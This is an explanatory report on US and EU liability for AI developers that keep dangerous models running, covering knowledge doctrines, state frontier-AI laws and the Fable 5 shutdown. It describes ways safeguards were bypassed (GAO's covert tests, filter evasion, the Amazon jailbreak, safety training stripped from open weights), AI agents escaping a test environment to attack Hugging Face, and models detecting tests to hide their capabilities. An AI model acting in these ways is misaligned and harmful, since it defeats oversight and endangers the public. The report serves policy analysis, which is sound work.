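# Financial penalties for AI companies that keep models running after learning they can assist mass-casualty attacks

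## What would such a penalty punish?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing one, the company that developed it usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These tests miss some dangerous abilities, and protections that worked at launch can stop working. A company may therefore learn, weeks or months after release, that a widely used model can give real help to someone planning to kill many people. US lawmakers and prosecutors are now arguing over what AI companies should pay when their models contribute to serious harm. One of the harder questions is what a company should owe if it keeps a model running after learning that it is dangerous, or doesn't disclose what it learned.

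Companies have already come close to this position. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, called its own decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with only a basic scientific education. By September 2026 it was less sure still. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company wrote that older models such as Claude Opus 4 had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models "we cannot make that same assurance".

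### Continued operation and concealment

Such a penalty could punish a company for keeping a model available after learning that it can help with a mass-casualty attack, or for hiding that finding from regulators or the public.

Leaving the model running and concealing the problem are separate acts. Suppose a company reports the problem to a regulator within the hour but leaves the model on for a month because customers depend on it. It has hidden nothing, but anyone with an account can still get help with an attack. Now suppose the company switches the model off at once and tells no one why. The model can no longer help anyone, but a rival whose filter has the same flaw doesn't learn about it, and the police have no reason to look for a user who already got help.

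A company that kept its model running can argue that a sudden shutdown would have hurt the hospitals or businesses relying on it, and sometimes that will be true. Failing to report the problem is harder to defend. Publishing the details of a broken filter might attract attackers, but a confidential report to a regulator carries little of that risk.

Computer security already has a version of each duty. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces liability in that field partly to a developer's duty to patch and partly to coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling affected parties about a flaw in an orderly way. A company could patch a flaw promptly without disclosing it, or the reverse.

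Prosecutors may still allege both deception and endangerment in one case. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". According to the state, OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents reached the internet from that environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state also says OpenAI misled the public with assurances that such tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. These are allegations, and they concern a cyberattack involving experimental models rather than a released model's help with a weapon.

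### Capability, uplift and safeguards

A model's capabilities are what it can do and how well it can do it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts in one test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That score alone does not show that o3 brings a person any closer to a weapon, because the person still needs equipment, controlled materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures.

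Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model compared with what is available without it. To measure it, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. They can rarely use a real weapons task, since that might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they substitute harmless work with similar steps, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that are now out of date. A more recent study tested models without the relevant safeguards and found that they helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

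Anthropic also uses "uplift" retrospectively, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Before any attack, a company can only estimate how much its model would help. Its experts will base a finding of "meaningful help" on proxy tasks and their own judgment, and lawyers will later argue about whether that finding meant the company knew its model could assist an attack.

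A safeguard is a measure that stops a capable model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, watch accounts for signs of misuse and restrict who gets access. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists changes to a model's training or parameters that keep it from having the harmful knowledge at all. Filters leave the capability in the model, so if they fail, anyone who asks can use it.

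### How a released model becomes dangerous

Testers miss some dangers that are already present when a model is released. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers should respond to incidents, gives several reasons: the testing tools are new, the range of possible uses is enormous, and some kinds of misuse appear only once malicious people have access to the model. The problem has since grown. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which can hide dangerous capabilities from testers. Outsiders have also reportedly drawn stronger hacking abilities from some models than pre-release tests had found, by adding software that helps the model carry out a task.

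Safeguards also fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on those conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report. Even when filters run, researchers have got past them by claiming a legitimate purpose, asking about lesser-known chemical weapons, or using different terms.

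A model can become dangerous without changing, because people find new uses for it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Home-made AI agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour can now run continuously, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. In biology, the harmful use may look like ordinary science. ABC News describes a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, though the same research could lead to better vaccines.

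How much a company is to blame depends partly on how the danger arose. If a filter failed, the company had already judged the capability dangerous enough to need one, whereas a newly discovered use may have surprised everyone.

### What the developer can do about it

O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of responses open to a developer that learns of the danger, many of which stop short of shutting the model down. At the narrow end, the developer can ban individual users or cap the number of prompts. It can also filter particular outputs, remove features such as web browsing, or retrain the model to try to remove an ability. The most drastic options are to withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines, or destroy the model. The developer can also combine measures, for instance by closing general access while keeping a list of approved customers.

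Restricting one kind of request is a practical option. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it offer the model for other work. Anthropic also took the narrower step of banning the accounts of individual researchers whose work raised weapons concerns, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

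Full suspension is the most damaging option. It can break the applications customers have built and send those customers to competitors, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before much could depend on either product. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate far longer to pull a model that many other products use.

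If a company blocks every biology query within an hour and leaves the rest of the model running, it is still operating the model but has largely ended the wrong. A sensible penalty would depend on whether the dangerous help remained available, and on whether a measure narrower than a full shutdown could have stopped it. Few governments are in a good position to check. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and the same was true of reporting incidents and near misses. In the United States, a House bill of July 2026 would at least require developers of the most advanced systems to keep a working means of slowing or stopping them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office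 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Hosted and open-weight models

These options exist only for a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which users reach through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download and run them. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a saved or reposted copy and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the international spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

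A fine for each day of continued operation makes sense when the developer can shut the model down. With open weights, the release matters most, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If it learns of the danger after the release, it can do little more than stop offering the file, switch off any version it hosts, and warn people. A penalty for concealing the danger makes sense in both cases, because the developer is withholding information that others need.

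### The kinds of payment

US law has several ways to make a company pay, and they differ most in whether someone must be hurt first. The table shows the general rules, but individual statutes vary.

| Payment | What it is | Who receives it | Available if no attack happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A fine for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction | The state | Yes, if a law sets one for the conduct |
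| Compensatory damages | Money that makes good a victim's loss | The victim | Generally no, because there is no loss to make good |
| Punitive damages | Money beyond the loss, to punish and deter | Usually the victim | Generally no, because they accompany a claim for actual harm |
| Surrender of profits (disgorgement) | Handing over what the company gained from the wrong | The state or the people wronged | Sometimes, if someone can show which profits came from the wrong |
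| Criminal fine | Punishment after a conviction | The state | Yes, if a criminal law covers the conduct |

To win damages, a claimant usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and following industry practice may not be enough to defend the company. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The owner lost the case even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that sank without it. A court could likewise reject an AI developer's defence that its rivals also leave models running during repairs.

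Officials tend to ask for several of these payments together. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, wants a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators has called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Courts can also order a company to stop an activity, which may matter more than money while the danger lasts.

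### An invented case

The following case is invented, and its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue runs a hosted frontier model. On day 0, its safety staff discover that a safeguard has failed and that the model now gives meaningful help with making a biological weapon. Executives read a memo from the staff on day 3. The company fixes the safeguard on day 40. Until then, it keeps the model running with no interim restriction and earns $15 million a day from it after costs. It tells nobody outside the company, and no attack follows.

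Because the developer hosts the model, it could have switched it off on any of those days, or blocked biology queries and kept most of its customers. Keeping everything running protected up to $600 million in earnings. Whether the company itself knew during the three days before its executives read the memo is open to dispute. As long as nobody has died, no victim can claim compensatory or punitive damages, so any payment has to come through a civil penalty, a surrender of profits or a criminal fine. Each of those requires a law that applies even without a death.

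## When does a company know that its model can assist an attack?

In the invented case, safety staff discovered the failed safeguard on day 0 and executives read about it on day 3. If the law fined the company for each day it kept the model running after learning of the danger, someone would have to decide whether the count starts on day 0 or day 3. The company might also argue that it never knew, because a worrying test result doesn't prove that the model could help anyone carry out an attack. Courts have dealt with both issues in other industries.

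### Standards of knowledge

Actual knowledge means real awareness of a fact, and the Supreme Court applied that meaning strictly in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020). Intel had sent an employee documents explaining how his retirement money was invested, and he testified that he didn't remember reading them. The Court held that sending people a document does not prove they know what it says, although other evidence, such as a record that they opened the file, can help prove it. An AI company's executives could likewise argue that they didn't know what was in a test report they had been sent but hadn't read.

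Under a constructive knowledge standard, courts treat a company as knowing what a reasonable company would have found out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestos disease sued the manufacturers of the insulation. A federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of experts in their field and required them to keep up with the science and test their own products.

Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk. In civil cases such as *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court has included risks that the defendant either knew about or should have known about because they were so obvious. Criminal law usually requires that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. The Court applied that stricter test in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison officials who had failed to protect an inmate.

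Willful blindness covers people who avoid confirming what they already suspect. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer had done both, so the Court treated it as having known.

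A chief executive who strongly suspects that a bioweapons filter has failed, and cancels the test that would confirm it, would probably be considered willfully blind. An executive who never suspected a failure is not willfully blind, even if the company was careless, so a company could protect itself by testing less.

### What a company knows through its employees

Courts usually treat an employee's knowledge as the company's if it concerns that employee's job. A safety researcher's finding about a model and biological weapons would almost certainly count, while a salesperson's memory of an online rumour about the same model probably wouldn't. Some laws instead depend on what a particular officer knew, and in fraud cases many courts look for at least one person who had the guilty state of mind.

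The harder cases arise when no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank was legally required to report such withdrawals and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, and other employees knew other parts, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that when companies divide work among employees, they also divide up what each employee knows.

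Other courts have resisted this "collective knowledge" doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to apply it to a law against defrauding the government, because a claimant could then prove a guilty state of mind by combining innocent facts held by people who had never spoken to one another. Critics also point out that the evidence against the bank suggested that individual employees knew of the duty and ignored it, so the doctrine may not have been needed.

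An AI company could easily divide its knowledge this way. One team might know that a filter had stopped running on some accounts, while another knew that the unfiltered model gave dangerous help with biology. Under the Bank of New England approach, the company would know that dangerous help was reaching users, but under the narrower approach it might not know until someone connected the two facts.

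### What puts a company on notice

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how well each would show that a company knew its model gave an attacker real help. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can prove | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | The company's own staff found the ability. A test comparing people with and without the model also measures uplift. | Whether success at a harmless stand-in task predicts success with a weapon |
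| Outside red-team report | The company received a specific warning on a known date. | Whether an ordinary attacker could repeat the result, and whether other tools give the same help |
| User logs | Someone asked for dangerous help, and the model gave or refused it. | Whether any employee read the conversation, and what the user intended |
| A real attack | An attacker used the model. | Whether the attacker needed it |

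A real attack comes last because an attacker may use a chatbot without depending on it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, and that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that an Al Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. These attackers might all have found similar material elsewhere, but after such a case the company can hardly treat that kind of misuse as hypothetical.

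Logs are much stronger evidence of what a company knew if an employee has read them. In February 2026 a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT assisted the attacker and that the company had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's long-range planning. Proving that would show that OpenAI knew about one dangerous user, which is different from knowing that its model is dangerous in general.

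### Two tests from autumn 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, all four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators set off safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, and got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

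GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and labelled them A to D, and its public summary doesn't match letters to names, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes. Each company still now knows that its own platform failed, because all four did, even if it can't tell from the summary whether the plan was for a bomb or an attack on the grid. The companies probably also had records of the suspended accounts months before the report came out.

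Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested far more systems in less depth. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the group tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests a terrorist might make, and that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. A model could therefore refuse nearly every request and still fail, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how much help an attacker would get from a typical failing model.

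*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that every model failed once someone had removed its safety training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, saw its score fall from 97 to about 3. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal use. The researchers also counted more than 29,000 listings on Hugging Face that promoted models without safeguards, though they found almost no evidence of extremist groups using such tools. A good test score on the original version would therefore be a weak defence for the developer of an open-weight model.

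### Harmful answers and meaningful help

GAO acknowledges that the information in its plans wasn't new. The chatbots assembled it into a workable plan within hours, where a person might have needed weeks or months. That speed matters even if, as a company could argue, a library offers the same facts. Planning takes time and skill, and an attacker who gets a plan the same day is more dangerous than one who gives up halfway through a month of research.

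The GAO test is good evidence that ordinary techniques can defeat the safeguards, but weaker evidence of uplift. In its summary, GAO describes no comparison group that had only the internet, and warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Tech Against Terrorism scored answers, so its results are even weaker evidence of what a person could do with those answers.

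Whether a company knows that its model can assist an attack can depend on what the model is compared with. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Under that wording, a company could argue that a textbook already provides the information, but not that a rival's chatbot does. If rival models counted, every company could claim that its own model added nothing, even when all of them together had made attacks much easier.

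### The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June 2026, when the US government forced two of its models offline. The dispute was about hacking rather than a weapon, but it raised the same question of whether a reported safeguard failure showed that a released model was dangerous.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has extra safeguards meant to keep the public from using that ability. A US official said a Mythos model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems during a joint exercise, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

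Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that other companies' models worried him too. Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

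Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

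At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under export control law, the company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

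In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

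The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for named organisations on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

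Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests.

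Anthropic clearly knew about the jailbreak before the letter arrived, but it is much more doubtful that it knew of a serious danger. The comparison tests are Anthropic's own, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it, also told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the findings. The government has said it made an evaluation, but this is hard to weigh without the results. A few days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order's legal basis was plausible but the facts were murky.

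The form of the order also matters to the question of knowledge. An essay for the Harvard Law Review describes Lutnick's letter as an "is informed" notice. Export rules forbid some transfers only if the exporter knows who will use the goods or for what, and being aware that such a use or user is highly probable counts as knowing. An "is informed" notice avoids a dispute over what the exporter knew by telling the company directly that it needs a licence. From 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't claim ignorance of the order, though it could still dispute the government's reasons. The threatened penalties were for disobeying the letter, not for the three days Fable 5 had already been running with the flaw.

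### Company thresholds as evidence

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do if a model had them. Suppose a framework commits the company to restricting any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and an internal memo reports that a model can do this. A prosecutor who obtains the memo would hardly need to prove that the finding was serious, because the company had already described that ability as dangerous in its framework.

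Few AI companies' safety frameworks set clear risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure, so a company could deny that its model had crossed them. Most companies also promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

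Even a company with a clear threshold may be unsure whether its model can assist an attack. In 2025, Anthropic added protections because it could not rule out that its model would help novices. That uncertainty is not actual knowledge, and it probably does not meet the high probability that willful blindness requires. It could still support a finding of recklessness if the company later let those protections lapse.

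After the June shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. It also promised to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. If the industry adopts such a scale, a company's own dated score for a jailbreak would be valuable evidence of what it knew and when. But Anthropic proposes counting weaker AI models among the existing tools, so scores would fall as models improved across the industry.

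A company's publicity can also count against it. Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus on the export order: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Such general warnings show that a company took a capability seriously, but not that it knew a particular safeguard had failed.

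### Days 0 to 40

Under the ordinary rule about employees, the company in the invented case would probably be treated as knowing on day 0, because finding dangerous abilities is the safety staff's job and what they learned counts as the company's knowledge. If only executives' knowledge counted, the company would not know until day 3, because under *Sulyma* an unread memo isn't knowledge. The company earned $45 million between those two dates, out of the $600 million it made before the fix.

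A court could also find that a company had constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known earlier than it did. Suppose the filter stopped working 20 days before anyone noticed, and a reasonable company would have checked it every week. A court could then date the company's knowledge to about two weeks before anyone noticed.

Willful blindness would matter only if the facts were a little worse, for example if an executive had heard on day 1 that the filter had probably failed and told the staff to hold the memo until after a product launch. The company could then no longer rely on the date when the executives read the memo. A busy executive who simply hadn't opened it would not meet the *Global-Tech* test.

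From day 3 the company can hardly deny that it knew of the staff's finding. It can still argue that the finding rested on stand-in tasks, and that nobody knew the model would help with a real weapon. Anthropic's defence in June, that other models could do the same, would be harder to use here, because the company's own staff had concluded that the help was meaningful. The argument about stand-in tasks might succeed under a law that requires actual knowledge that the model can assist an attack. It would be much weaker under a recklessness standard, because the executives knew of a serious risk for 37 days and did not even block biology queries.

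## Which laws in force could fine the company now?

In the hypothetical case, executives leave the model running for 37 days after learning that it gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. As of December 2026, two AI laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, could lead to a fine. New York and Illinois have enacted laws much like California's, but neither state can impose fines under them until January 2027.

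California's law penalizes a company for breaking its own published safety rules or misleading people about the risk. Keeping a dangerous model available does not in itself violate that law or the New York and Illinois laws. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering this conduct, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask them to withdraw a model.

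### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

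The company in the invented case has $40 billion in revenue, so it easily passes the second test. Whether it passes the first depends on how much computation it used to train the model. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computation would fall outside the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft of the bill, warned that the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may decline as training becomes more efficient.

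The statute's full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A large developer risks a fine if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

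The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for it.

The last item is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to stop. "Frontier AI framework" is the law's name for the kind of safety framework many developers already publish. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no standard for what the developer commits to on each one. If the company in the invented case promised in its framework to block biology queries whenever a bioweapons filter fails, it broke that promise by leaving the queries open, and California could fine it. If it promised only to consider blocking them, it may have complied just by discussing whether to do so. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed used this weaker kind of wording.

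A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Executives who read the safety memo on day 3 could weaken the promise on day 4 and publish the new version on day 34. That could reduce a violation of several weeks to one of a few days, though the change wouldn't excuse the days before it, and the state might argue that the old version misled people while it stayed online.

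SB 53's other duties mostly don't apply to this case. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but discovering a danger months later doesn't require one. A weapons risk becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused harm, and no attack has happened here. The ban on misleading statements would matter if the company had told a customer on day 10 that its biology safeguards were working, but in the invented case it said nothing to anyone.

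SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention knowledge, so on this point it is stricter than the knowledge standards that courts apply elsewhere. A company can break its own framework without any executive realising it, so whether the company knew on day 0 or day 3 would mainly affect the size of the fine.

SB 53 gives the state no power of its own to order a model offline, so the attorney general could sue for the fine while the model kept running.

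### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. So, as in California, the duty closest to stopping a dangerous model is the company's duty to follow its own framework.

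RAISE uses California's computation and revenue thresholds and applies to developers that make their models available in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A cloud provider that kept renting out someone else's dangerous model would therefore owe no fine under RAISE.

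Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the sums "modest" and explains that the state attorney general brings the cases, while the Department of Financial Services handles regulation and reports on that work each year.

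Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework and follow it begins on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). During 2027, Illinois could therefore fine the company for a misleading statement about its bioweapons safeguards, but not for ignoring its own rules about them.

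The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same companies as SB 53 and sets the same maximum fines as New York. Only the attorney general can seek them. Unlike California's law, it also requires a yearly audit, starting in 2028, by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who read the memo from day 3 could find out what the company did for the next 37 days, though perhaps not until months later.

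From January 2027, SB 315 will also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so the rule applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. Illinois will have no daily fine for running a model that the company knows can help someone build a weapon. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to keep a current filing on their ownership and business, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

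Illinois's daily fine might also affect how courts count violations of the framework duty. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 defines a single violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly cap the fine for a continuing violation at a daily amount. An attorney general could argue that each of the 40 days was a new violation. The maximum fine would then be $40 million in California and $118 million in New York or Illinois, with up to $1 million for the first day and up to $3 million for each of the other 39. The company would reply that it committed one violation that lasted 40 days. In Illinois, it could add that the legislature set a daily fine for the disclosure statement and chose not to set one for the framework duty.

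Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a national standard in practice, because frontier developers offer their models everywhere. The laws would lose that status if Congress overrode them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, a threshold one tenth as high as California's. The Commission can add other models, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. The rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue, and they cover American developers that offer their models in the EU.

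Article 55 of the act requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the use of a model already on the market. Leaving a bioweapons filter broken for 40 days with no interim restriction looks like a breach of that duty, whatever the company had promised in its framework. The company could have blocked biology queries on the first day, so it would have a weak defense if it argued that it was working on a repair and that mitigating a risk doesn't have to mean switching a model off.

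Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, which the three state laws don't provide for. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. But the Commission would first have to find out about the danger, and the company in the invented case told nobody.

Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.2 billion, twice what it earned by leaving the model running. Only the Commission enforces these rules and sets the fine, and it must consider the infringement's seriousness and duration. It must also show that the company acted intentionally or at least negligently, so executives would gain little by not reading a safety memo.

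These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect that month, postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for those systems are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

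OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must take suitable measures, which can include restricting or recalling it. This is closer to a promise to stop running a dangerous model than anything in the state laws, although each company chooses its own level.

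### The bans that lawmakers dropped

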